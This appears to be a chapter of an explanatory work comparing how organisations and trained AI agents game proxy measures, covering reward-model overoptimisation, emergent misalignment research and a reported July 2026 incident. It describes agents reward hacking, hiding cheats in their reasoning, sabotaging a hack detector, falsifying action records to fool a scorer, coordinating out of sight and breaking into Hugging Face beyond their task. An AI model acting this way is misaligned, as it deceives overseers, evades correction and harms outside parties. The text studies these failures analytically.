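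In best-of-$n$ sampling, a large increase in search moves behaviour only a little. The divergence from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so going from 1,000 answers to 60,000 raises it from about 6 to 10. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy produced by the last one, so the distance keeps growing. Gold scores were better after optimising against larger proxies and against proxies trained on more data. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences.

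The gold model is a convenient substitute for people, and the curves leave out any gap between what raters choose and what they want. But the curves have held up in at least one other setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model to exploit. The formula for reinforcement learning still fitted the results, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

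### Smooth decline or sudden shift?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that true reward can fall with little warning as neural networks get larger. They trained agents on nine faulty proxies in four simulated settings (road traffic, a Covid epidemic, blood sugar control and an Atari game) and varied network size by factors of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks got lower true reward. For four of those five, true reward dropped abruptly at a certain size, and the agent's behaviour visibly changed.

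In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true goal was short journeys and gentle acceleration, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which briefly slowed the traffic. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road instead. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, but the stopped cars could not finish their journeys.

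That proxy was negatively correlated with the true goal, but it was the exception. In most of the other tasks, the proxy and the goal were strongly positively correlated, and the agents still gamed some of these proxies. So a principal can't conclude that a measure is safe to optimise just because it has tracked the goal well so far.

The count of five is open to dispute because it depends on what the researchers called the true goal. In the blood sugar task, the "proxy" was the patient's health risk and the "true" goal was the expected cost of treatment. The larger networks kept patients safer by giving more insulin, which many doctors would call a success, but they did worse on the "true" goal because the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented.

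*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* seems to contradict the finding about size. A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as one with 1.2 billion, and didn't exploit the proxy any more than the smaller model did. This may be because the language models had already learned from human text, so their starting behaviour was sensible at either size, whereas the traffic agents had to learn everything from the reward. But the comparison covered only two sizes. Thaman's results from 2026 also suggest that capability alone doesn't determine how much a model exploits its proxy, since the two Claude models that used no exploits were about as capable as o3.

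### Walking into a wall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation of why the true score often rises before it falls. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face. The point can't leave the shape, so it then slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy.

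A walk in a field works the same way. Suppose an employer wants a walker to go 15 degrees west of north but tells him to go north-east. The two directions are 60 degrees apart, so each metre he walks takes him half a metre in the direction his employer wants. When he reaches a wall running east to west, he can only get further north-east by following it east, and each metre of that loses about a quarter of a metre in the direction his employer wants. The instruction was equally faulty throughout, but it did no harm until he reached the wall.

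Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop training. If the angle between the proxy and the true goal is at most $\theta$, training should end once each unit of movement raises the proxy by less than $\sin\theta$ times what it would if it went straight in the proxy's direction. In the field example, $\theta$ is 60° and $\sin\theta$ is 0.87. The walker gains 1 per metre going north-east but only 0.71 following the wall, which is less than 0.87, so the walker should stop at the wall.

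In the experiments, the rule never let the true reward fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The walker's employer might instead have wanted him to go slightly south of east, which is also 60 degrees from north-east. Following the wall would then have been almost exactly right, and stopping would have missed the gain, but the rule has to guard against both possibilities.

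Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. A developer can't use that figure to estimate how likely this pattern is in a real project. The environments were small, with at most a few hundred situations, and Karwowski and colleagues drew the rewards at random, while developers design theirs for a purpose.

### What complete optimisation would do

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked how much harm an incomplete proxy can do if the agent never stops optimizing it. Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100.

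Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16 (the starting figures are invented). The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because the other two are harder to measure. This helps at first, since the site had too little of both. If the agent shifts resources evenly, it reaches 5 units of all four, a total of 20, which is the highest possible. But the proxy can still rise, so the agent continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

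Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a much stronger result, which rests on these assumptions:

- The principal values several attributes of the world, and more of any one is always better.
- Resources are limited. Raising an attribute uses them up, and lowering one frees them, however low it already is.
- The proxy omits at least one attribute, always rises with those it includes, and never changes.
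- The agent optimises completely, which means that it gets the proxy as high as the available resources allow, or as close to that as anyone cares to specify.
- For any level of value, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

Under these assumptions, the agent eventually reduces the principal's value to or below any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The website's loss was modest because pushing diversity below zero would have freed no resources.

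The proof does not require the agent to be a machine. The English eye clinic's proxy omitted follow-up care, which could fall low enough for patients to go blind. But the proof assumes complete optimisation, which organisations usually don't achieve. A target of 75% also breaks the requirement that the proxy always rises, since a service gains little by exceeding the target. Training with a pass-or-fail reward breaks it in the same way. This may be a reason to prefer thresholds for both organisations and learned systems, even though they let good performers slacken.

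Recent theory has concentrated on how capable the agent is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment and picks whatever behaviour best serves a fixed proxy based only on outcomes. They argue that almost any such proxy leads a sufficiently capable agent to disaster, unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. On this account, the danger comes from competence. An untrained humanoid robot acting at random will probably fall over and lie there, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. Marklund and colleagues also claim that limiting capability by the right amount both avoids the disaster and produces something useful.

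All of this depends on the agent maximising its proxy, and Turner argues that training seldom produces a reward maximiser. The belief-changing experiments on o3 weaken his objection but don't remove it, because a model that often favours its grader's preferences is still very different from one that takes every available step to satisfy them.

### What holds people back

Two things limit how hard the teacher in the invented example pushes on the measure. One is that each additional unit of effort is harder for her than the last. With a bonus of 1, her effort on tested skills is 2, and the school would have to triple the bonus to raise it to 4. This limits honest work more than gaming, which often takes little effort. A scheduler in Phoenix, for example, could record a long wait as zero by typing a different date.

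She also holds back because she cares about what nobody measures. If her satisfaction from untested teaching falls from 1 to zero, she does none of it, with or without a bonus. Conscience varies between people, and it can wear down, as it did among the Army officers who stopped noticing that their forms were false. Pressure can also overwhelm it. MIT Sloan reports Holmström's view that employees who distort results under heavy targets are not evil, but feel they have to produce the figures somehow to keep their jobs.

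Fear of losing a job is part of a wider effect of how far ahead people look in their careers. A surgeon who hopes to be at the same hospital in ten years has reason to avoid a trick that will come to light in two. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Bengt Holmstrom and the Black Box of the Firm* notes that the prospect of keeping a job can motivate as effectively as a payment today, but can also lead the surgeon to spend the hospital's money on things that mainly help her own career. Employers can make people look further ahead by delaying pay. Holmström says it was clearly unsound for companies in the 1990s to let executives sell their share options so quickly, because this rewarded them before the results of their decisions were known.

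A longer horizon appears to have the opposite effect in training. Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward fell less when they trained short-sighted agents, which give later rewards little weight. The likely explanation is that an agent in training usually has only more of the same proxy ahead of it, so looking further ahead makes it better at finding routes to a high score. A surgeon who looks ahead also has to consider lawsuits, colleagues' opinions and former patients, none of which is part of this year's target.

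### What holds training back

A model doesn't tire, and a longer solution doesn't lower its reward unless the developer penalises each step. Such a penalty may encourage cheating, because a shortcut such as copying the grader's answers takes fewer steps. The restraints on training therefore have to come mostly from the developer.

Developers can limit how hard a learned system pushes on its measure by stopping training early or by penalising distance from the starting model. In the doubling exploit example, stopping after ten updates gives the same result as letting training settle under a penalty of strength $\lambda = 0.1$, because both multiply each starting probability by $e^{10 \times \text{reward}}$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found much the same in practice. A penalty on KL divergence made the gold score level off sooner but did not improve it at any given distance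 from the starting model, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

The penalty makes the model's earlier habits matter more. Without it, an exploit that starts at one run in a million takes over only ten updates later than one that starts at one in a thousand. With the penalty at 0.1, the more common exploit settles at about half of all runs and the rarer one at about 0.1%. Good habits from pretraining and from examples therefore do little to hold back an exploit unless they are combined with a limit on how far training can go. This combination is the closest thing in training to the teacher's interest in her untested work, though it does not depend on the model caring about anything.

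Such a limit can't guarantee safety, because a small change in the right place can have a large effect. Raising an exploit from 0.1% of runs to 50% requires a KL divergence of only about 2.8, less than half that of best-of-1,000 sampling. The penalty also restricts good changes as much as bad ones.

Developers can also replace the proxy during training by collecting new human judgements and training a new reward model. If the fitted curve holds, doing this $k$ times over a total distance $d$ adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. Retraining helps with errors that appear only when behaviour moves away from what the reward model was trained on, but not with ordinary noise in the proxy, which each new reward model would also have.

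Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion from their own model. If the principal keeps revising the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most, each round can leave the principal better off, provided the agent doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for people to react. A measure that would be safe with a slow agent can therefore be dangerous with a fast one, even if both would eventually lead to the same outcome.

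### Don't organisations optimise just as hard?

An organisation has many people looking for ways to raise its score, and it may have decades to find them, as Soviet industry did. Suppose that imitation, promotion and dismissal doubled the odds of some trick every year, as each update did in the example. The trick would spread from 0.1% of factories to half in ten years and to 99% in 17, long before the Soviet targets ended. A large workforce also resembles a large batch of attempts, since somebody in it will probably stumble on any available trick. The objection is therefore a good one about the strength of selection, because selection among organisations could go as far as selection in training if the measure stayed the same for long enough.

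The evidence in earlier sections suggests that neither organisations nor learned systems usually game their measures. The studies that Bevan and Hood gathered found gaming in only a minority of English health care units, and every model on Thaman's standard tasks worked without exploits in most runs. Agents hacked in more than half of the runs in *BAITBENCH*, but they had been instructed to get the best public score. These rates come from such different tests that they can't show whether organisations or learned systems push harder.

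The people in an organisation also don't all pursue the same score. At Phoenix, some staff objected to the gaming or reported it. Each had pay, loyalties and a conscience separate from the hospital's figures. In training, every update acts on one set of weights, and if a cautious habit keeps losing reward, the updates weaken it in every future run. An organisation can get a similar effect by removing people who object, but it has to remove them one at a time.

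The difference in speed is easier to defend, at least for selection. Star ratings came out once a year, so selection based on them had one round a year, while a training run can complete a great many rounds in the same time. The difference can disappear or even reverse when people respond to an incentive they foresee, because they can act before any selection takes place. A language-model agent that reasons about its grader doesn't have to wait either, because it can read about a new measure and look for a way around it in the same run.

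## How does gaming spread from one agent or task to another?

Gaming spreads among people partly by imitation. A scheduler learns from a colleague how to record a wait as zero, and a new platoon leader finds his sergeant already printing certificates. It also spreads because each new gamer can make it harder for everyone else to stay honest. This pressure drives the "Gresham's law" of gaming that Bevan and Hood describe, under which saints and honest triers turn into reactive gamers.

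Suppose a ministry ranks ten equally good hospitals every year and dismisses the managers of the bottom two. If nobody games, each manager has a 20% chance of being dismissed. If five of them game, and gaming always lifts a hospital above the honest ones, each of the other five has a 40% chance. Once eight are gaming, the two remaining honest managers are certain to be dismissed. If those two also start gaming, every manager's risk returns to 20%, but patients are worse off than when nobody gamed.

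England's key targets were fixed standards, so one hospital's false figures didn't make its neighbour miss a target. But they could lead to tighter targets later. The maximum wait for a planned operation fell from 12 months in the targets for March 2003 to nine months a year later. A ministry that believes inflated figures will think the tighter target is within reach, and hospitals that reported honestly then have to improve more to meet it. Comparison with peers can also put pressure on honest reporters without any formal ranking, as it did for the Army commander who would have reported 85% among colleagues reporting 100%.

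Bevan and Hood think that the openness of the star ratings made the problem worse, since everyone knew in advance what would count. They also conclude that the ratings seem to have increased the share of organisations that gamed. The evidence is thin, because nobody counted the organisations that gamed both before and after the ratings began. People do not always game, however. Bevan and Hood cite the economist Joseph Berliner, who wrote of "heroic periods" in the Soviet Union when large numbers of people gave planners correct information against their own interests, though he thought such periods exceptional.

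### Do small lies lead to larger ones?

Gaming can also spread within one person, from a small falsehood to a bigger one. In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016), participants advised a partner on how much money a jar of pennies held. When exaggerating paid the participant at the partner's expense, the exaggerations grew as the session went on. Some participants did the task in a brain scanner. As they repeated the lie, the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less. Larger drops in this response tended to come before larger increases in dishonesty.

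This fits the experience of the Army officers whose unease about false forms faded with repetition. But the experiment tested something narrower than what people usually mean by a slippery slope. Its participants told bigger versions of the same lie, for small sums, to a stranger, so it doesn't show whether someone who falsifies appointment dates becomes more likely to steal from the till. Researchers have directly tested learned systems for that wider kind of spread.

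### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Gaming can spread in learned systems in three ways. Copies of a model share weights, a habit learned on one task can carry over to others, and agents can pass methods to each other while they work.

Sharing weights is the simplest of these, because it needs no imitation. Once an update strengthens a trick, every copy made from those weights has the same tendency to use it. Training can also penalise honesty, much as the ministry's ranking does. In the earlier invented example of eight attempts, the update made the seven honest failures less probable only because the eighth attempt cheated and raised the average score. If all eight had failed, their scores would have been equal and the update would have changed nothing.

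In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied how far such a habit can carry over. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either by adding invented documents to its training or by describing the cheats in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where these cheats were possible, chosen from the programming tasks Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

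The researchers also tested the model on conduct that the training had never rewarded. Its behaviour on these tests got worse at about the point when it learned to cheat. It cooperated with people who had stated harmful aims, and it reasoned about hiding its own goals. In one test it worked as a programming assistant on the study's own code, and its task was to help build a detector for reward hacking. In 12% of attempts it tried to sabotage the work, which would have made models like it harder to catch. Standard safety training on chat-style prompts then made it behave well in chat, but it continued to misbehave when working as an agent.

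The researchers supplied the knowledge of the cheats and picked tasks where the cheats would work, so the 12% is not an estimate for any released model. The sabotage still needs explaining, because no reward had ever favoured it. The researchers suggest that it stems from pretraining. In the text a model learns from, characters who cheat tend to do other bad things as well, so strengthening the cheating may also strengthen a wider pattern of bad behaviour that includes it.

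They tested this by adding a line to the instructions in some training runs to tell the model that reward hacking was acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheated almost every time and earned the same rewards for it, but its misconduct on the other tests was 75–90% lower. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rewarding bad behaviour simply makes a system behave worse in general, because the rewarded behaviour had hardly changed.

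Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four smaller, openly available models in a similar setting, with instructions that ranged from requesting the cheats to forbidding them. Forbidding them delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it. When the instructions opposed cheating, the models' written reasoning often hid it or presented it as legitimate. One model could identify the tricks as reward hacks when asked, but described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking.

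### Does permission work that way in people?

Permission seems to keep behaviour from spreading in some everyday cases. A poker player who bluffs all evening doesn't go home and lie to his family, and a security consultant hired to break into a bank's network doesn't usually become a burglar. Because these acts are permitted, they aren't evidence of bad character, and permission seems to work in roughly the same way for the model.

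In the organisations described so far, permission mostly made gaming easier. Schedulers in Phoenix cited their supervisors' instructions, and Army officers used euphemisms that made a false report sound acceptable. If permission worked in people as it did in Anthropic's model, it should have protected these people from wider misconduct. Wong and Gerras's account suggests the opposite, since the officers grew more comfortable with each false form.

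The two kinds of permission differ in who gives them and who is deceived. Anthropic's researchers set the tests themselves and openly told the model that it could cheat on them, so a false pass deceived nobody. In Phoenix, a supervisor gave the permission, while headquarters and the patients still took the figures as true. The human equivalent of Anthropic's instruction would be for Army headquarters to announce that units may skip 41 days of required training and should say so on the form. The report would then be accurate, and nobody would get used to false reporting. When a supervisor gives permission privately, the report is still false and the supervisor has joined in the deception.

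Developers, unlike headquarters, can also include the permission during training and leave it out once people start using the model. Soldiers would remember both the announcement and the skipped training, and recruits who saw the skipping but hadn't heard the announcement might draw the wrong lesson. All of this is reasoning from examples, however. An experiment would need to take two groups of people who game the same measure at the same rate, one with open permission and one without, and compare their honesty on a different task.

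### Catching a trick from a colleague

Hu and colleagues at Meta and Duke University focused mainly on the third route. Developers increasingly split a programming job among several agents, with one planning, another writing code and a third checking it. The researchers asked whether a cheat one agent had learned in training would spread to agents that had never learned it.

The researchers used a leaky test program, which ran whatever files an agent submitted and which agents could exploit in three known ways. For example, an agent could add a configuration file that made failed tests count as passed. The researchers also ran a stricter program, which didn't affect the agents' rewards. They counted a submission as a hack only if it contained one of the three tricks, passed the leaky tests and failed the strict ones. This method misses any new trick, but it rarely counts honest work as cheating.

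The sources were two small models that had learned to cheat in training. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B had learned mainly to add the configuration file, and Gemma-3-12B mainly to end the test program early with a signal of success. The researchers then gave other models a few of one source's passing submissions, all from different tasks, as reference material. Nobody told these target models to cheat. The table shows how often some of them cheated after seeing submissions from the Qwen source.

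| Target model | Hacks after 3 examples | Hacks after 10 examples | Hacks during revision, after an initial failure (10 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

A small model can therefore pass its habit to a much stronger one. Most of the openly available targets hardly ever picked it up, perhaps because they couldn't recognise or implement the trick. GPT-5.5 is certainly capable enough, so its low figures in the first two columns probably reflect its training. It used the trick more often when its first attempt had failed and it could revise its code after seeing the error report. The last column covers only tasks that the target failed at first, so it isn't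 directly comparable with the others, and its figures vary widely between repetitions.

Some of this copying may have been unwitting. The configuration-file trick spread much more readily than the early exit, which Claude Opus 4.7 adopted only 18.6% of the time after ten examples. Hu and colleagues suggest that the file looks like ordinary testing equipment that a careful programmer would reuse, whereas the exit has no visible connection to the problem. Similarly, a new clerk who copies the office spreadsheet may unknowingly inherit a formula that hides late cases.

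The researchers then took the source away. They built chains in which each agent learned only from the passing work of the agent before it, so that from the second link onwards nobody had met the original cheat. Whether the trick survives can be worked out roughly as follows. Suppose a small share $x$ of the work in circulation consists of hacks, and each agent looks at $k$ examples. It then has a chance of about $kx$ of seeing a hack. If it adopts a hack that it sees with probability $\theta$, about $k\theta x$ of its own attempts will be hacks. If $u$ is the share of tasks that it solves honestly, the share of hacks in the passing work that it hands on is about

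$$\frac{k\theta}{u}\,x = \mathcal{R}x.$$

The hack spreads if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, as with the reproduction number of a disease. Honest successes lower $\mathcal{R}$ by diluting the hacks. Suppose an agent sees five examples and adopts a hack 10% of the time. If it can solve 80% of the tasks honestly, $\mathcal{R}$ is about 0.6 and the hack fades. If it can solve only 25%, $\mathcal{R}$ is 2 and the hack's share doubles at each link in the chain while it remains small.

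The experimental results were consistent with this. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. On tasks that a model solved honestly no more than half the time, the hacks persisted in several chains, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the early exit became more common than at the start. Agents added comments to the code that justified the exit, and these became more frequent and more persuasive from link to link. Qwen3-235B was also more likely to copy the later version. When it was revising its code after failing a task, it adopted the exit 16% of the time after seeing ten examples from the original source, and 79% of the time after seeing ten from the sixth link of a Gemini chain.

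The formula should apply loosely to people as well. An Army with 41 days too few has a low $u$, and officers who see each other's reports have a high $k$. Nobody has measured $\theta$ for captains, but the formula suggests that an impossible requirement both tempts each officer individually and removes honest examples that newcomers might have learned from.

Hacking also spreads through instructions. When the Qwen source wrote plans in ordinary language for other models to implement, hacks appeared with every target the researchers tried, whereas an untrained version of the same planner produced almost none. Llama 3.3 70B had almost never adopted the hack from the Qwen source's code, but it produced one on 41% of problems when the planner could revise its plan along the way. A model that rarely copies hacks from another model's code may therefore still produce them when following that model's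 plan.

An agent can help gaming spread without gaming anything itself. In another test, a coordinating model assigned each task to one of four programming agents after looking at their past work and test results. Several coordinators gave more work to the cheating agent than to an honest version of the same model, because the cheating agent had a better record. A ministry does something similar when it keeps the managers who hit their targets. If the agents share their work, giving more of it to the cheating agent also exposes more of them to the cheat.

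Reviewing code before accepting it reduced the hacks, whether an agent checked its own work or a separate model did. But most separate checkers let more hacks through when they could see that the code had passed its tests, and the strictest rejected some genuine solutions.

### The message board of July 2026

In these experiments, researchers decided who saw whose work. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the agents arranged that for themselves.

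OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each task names a weakness in a program, and the agent has to use it to obtain a hidden string called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that about 30–40% of the programs unintentionally can't be broken into through the named weakness. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work at METR and Redwood Research, reconstructed what the agents did with such tasks.

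Agents had begun leaving each other messages before the test. OpenAI reports that in May, during training, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began adding their own. On July 6, after agents had broken into the store, OpenAI replaced it with a new one, which erased all the messages. Two days later, agents were leaving messages again by a different method. Most of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier notes were in use. That timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the practice persisted in the model's weights after OpenAI erased the messages.

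The main board began when one agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to keep all of these agents isolated.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks. Most of what they did later was an attempt to deceive a reviewer that didn't exist. In the earlier inequality for a manager's decision to game, the chance of being caught was the manager's own estimate. Here, the agents' mistaken estimate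 of that chance made their gaming far more elaborate.

### Assignments, vetoes and sacrifices

The agents soon divided up the work. The one that had started the board handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This successor sent hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the successor. The agents adopted conventions for claiming a job, asking others to hold off and vetoing a plan. After one agent impersonated another by accident, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, though at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

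Several projects depended on agents risking their own tasks. An agent could learn some things about the scorer only by submitting its work, which ended its run, or by trying something that might crash its system. Coordinators therefore appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. Recruiters told one reluctant agent that it had already spoiled its chances by seeing the flag, that its sacrifice would help hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The agent appears to have gone ahead.

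Many of the agents that volunteered for such sacrifices had little to lose, because they thought the scorer would fail them anyway or had almost no budget left. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment removed it from its own run minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its score greater than the value of the information. Others gave up more. One that still had a very large budget first objected that it would forfeit its own chance, then agreed that this chance was probably close to zero.

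The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort. Agents hoped the company's systems would hold information about how the scorer worked. After one found a way in on July 11, others stopped their current work to join, and about 700 took part. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 were trying to help their peers. The categories overlap, and the investigators didn't have time to check them closely.

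The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An Army captain might also have cited an impossible task and peers who were already doing the same thing. But one agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board for consent to email the owner of a restricted dataset, and dropped the plan when a third objected that this would be manipulating a real person. The group could enforce a limit when a member proposed one, but hardly any members proposed limits.

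### Whom the agents tried to deceive

At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained small tests in which the recorded action or its result was false. When agents gave a reason, it was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. They did not try to disguise their reasoning, which anyone at OpenAI could have read. This was deceptive gaming, because the definition includes misleading whatever scores the agent, but it had little in common with an employee hiding something from a boss.

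There were some exceptions. Agents often looked for ways around automated security checks, and a few gave innocent descriptions of harmful changes to Hugging Face's code, which could have misled its staff. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to avoid human notice, but they say their searches could have missed stronger cases.

The investigation had considerable limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, made errors that they caught only later, and could have deliberately misled them without their noticing. They expect its summaries to judge the agents too favourably and possibly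 overstate how well they coordinated. They couldn't run the research model that did most of the work in the attack. OpenAI removed some details before publication, but the investigators noted any removal they considered important to their conclusions. Their remit excluded events after July 13 and how training had produced the behaviour.

### An organisation made of copies

The agents recruited, delegated, pressured each other and justified their actions by pointing to the group. They also wasted effort on theories that turned out to be wrong and got in each other's way, as people in organisations do. It is therefore hard to maintain that people conspire while machines only find loopholes by accident.

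The causes were different, however. Gresham's law depends on honest participants losing more as others cheat. These agents weren't competing for a limited number of passes, so an agent that ignored the board lost nothing when others succeeded. Gaming spread because agents shared what they had found, often with no benefit to their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents using others' work without contributing. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings, so they may have treated an unfamiliar agent's assignment as a legitimate instruction. A hospital manager would usually welcome that kind of helpfulness, but would struggle to get it from 1,200 employees who had never met.

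Shared weights also make it harder to tell whether a behaviour spread from one agent to another. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same research model. Two of them independently invented personal mailboxes on the board within five hours of each other, and at least three falsified records of their actions before the method that everyone later copied appeared. If two hospitals adopt the same odd practice in one week, an investigator will look for the meeting or memo that connects them, but copies of one model may adopt the same practice without any such connection.

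The agents' similarity also seems to have left the group without whistleblowers. At Phoenix, some staff had objected and two doctors had gone public. In the July transcripts, between three and six agents considered telling a human what was going on, but none of them tried. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it.

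## What can the people in charge see and correct?

None of the agents in the July 2026 incident told a person what the group was doing, so OpenAI had to find out some other way. A *feedback channel* is any way a principal learns about the true goal other than through the proxy. For example, a health service has surveys, inspections and complaints, and a model developer has logs and hidden tests.

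Without such a channel, the principal learns very little from a report of success. Bevan and Hood describe four situations in which a hospital may report meeting its target. It may be doing well, neglecting unmeasured work, defeating the target's purpose or doctoring its data. Someone who uses a software agent faces similar possibilities when the tests pass. The program may work well, it may work but be impossible to maintain, or the agent may have hard-coded the expected answers or altered the test report.

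Falsified data and harm caused by meeting a target call for different evidence. An auditor can catch falsified data by comparing a hospital's reported figures with its original records, but this check would have found nothing wrong at the English eye clinic, which did see its new patients on time. The harm to its other patients showed up in clinical incident forms, which were unrelated to the target.

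Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between "dials", which give readings a manager can act on, and "tin openers", which only give a reason to investigate. Most indicators are tin openers, but a ministry that rewards hospitals on them is treating them as dials.

### Asking the patients

According to official figures, 96% of patients in English emergency departments were seen within four hours in 2004/05, but only 77% of patients reported this in a Healthcare Commission survey. The share of patients over the limit was therefore nearly six times as high in the survey (23%) as in the official figures (4%).

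The survey was useful because it reached patients, who weren't rewarded for meeting the target and so had no reason to round five hours down to four. But a patient may misremember her wait, or start counting while she is still in an ambulance outside. The National Audit Office also found weaknesses in how hospitals recorded these times, and some of their information systems were over ten years old. The survey therefore shows that something is wrong with the figures, but it can't distinguish gaming from poor records.

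Patient surveys also support part of what the hospitals claimed. In a survey for 2002/03, 69% of patients reported being seen within four hours, and that share rose over the next two years. The rise is better evidence of real progress than the official figures, because staff could not have produced it by changing their records.

### Auditors, inspectors and their limits

Patients can't see everything that affects a target, such as how an ambulance service has classified their call. The eight-minute target covered only emergency calls labelled immediately life-threatening, and the share of calls given that label ranged from under 10% to over 50% across services. Unclear definitions may explain much of this variation, but a service could also improve its figures by choosing which calls to label.

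An auditor can check reporting decisions against the original records. Spot checks in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 of 41 hospital trusts, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. An auditor who looked only for deliberate misreporting would have missed most of the trusts with wrong figures, but treating every error as deliberate would have meant falsely accusing many clerks.

Inspectors who visit in person also hear things that organisations leave out of the reports they submit. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where a member of staff gives inspectors a useful tip at nearly every inspection. They think a visit might have revealed the problems in the Bristol heart surgery unit, whose staff were distressed by what was happening. When they were writing, however, England was moving towards self-assessment and data that regulators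 could study without a visit.

A feedback channel can become another proxy once people know that someone will act on it. A statistical test applied to old death records would have identified Harold Shipman in 1988, ten years before the last of his known murders. Bevan and Hood expect that if Shipman had known about the test, he would have kept his figures below its threshold, while many innocent doctors would have come under suspicion. They also report anecdotal evidence that publishing surgeons' death rates makes some surgeons reluctant to take high-risk patients, who stand to gain the most from an operation. The typical death rate is about 2%, so one extra death can greatly change a surgeon's figures for the year.

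Bevan and Hood recommend uncertainty about targets, and they would extend it to monitoring. With speed cameras, for example, drivers may know where a camera is but not whether it is on.

### The body count in Vietnam

In the Second World War, American commanders could follow their progress on a map. The war in Vietnam had no clear front line, and *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) describes how the Army struggled to find other signs of whether it was winning. In February 1966, Washington gave General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, several goals, including inflicting losses on the enemy as fast as it could field new men. Small Wars Journal's *The On-Going Battle for the Soul of the Army* traces the body count to this idea of a "crossover point", beyond which the enemy could no longer replace its dead.

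To know whether they had reached that point, commanders had to count bodies. Units reported the enemy dead after each fight, often from dense jungle. Daddis lists possible kills, double-counting and estimates among the sources of error, all of which can be honest mistakes. But units also exaggerated, and some reported dead civilians as enemy fighters.

The pressure to inflate body counts came from above. In *Patriots*, a collection of memories of the war, Douglas Kinnard, an officer who later became a political scientist, recalled overhearing a colonel tell a general that the enemy were getting harder to find. *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) quotes the general's reply: "Well, brigade commanders aren't." In a 1970 Army study, junior officers said they were given quotas and sent out to recount until they had enough bodies.

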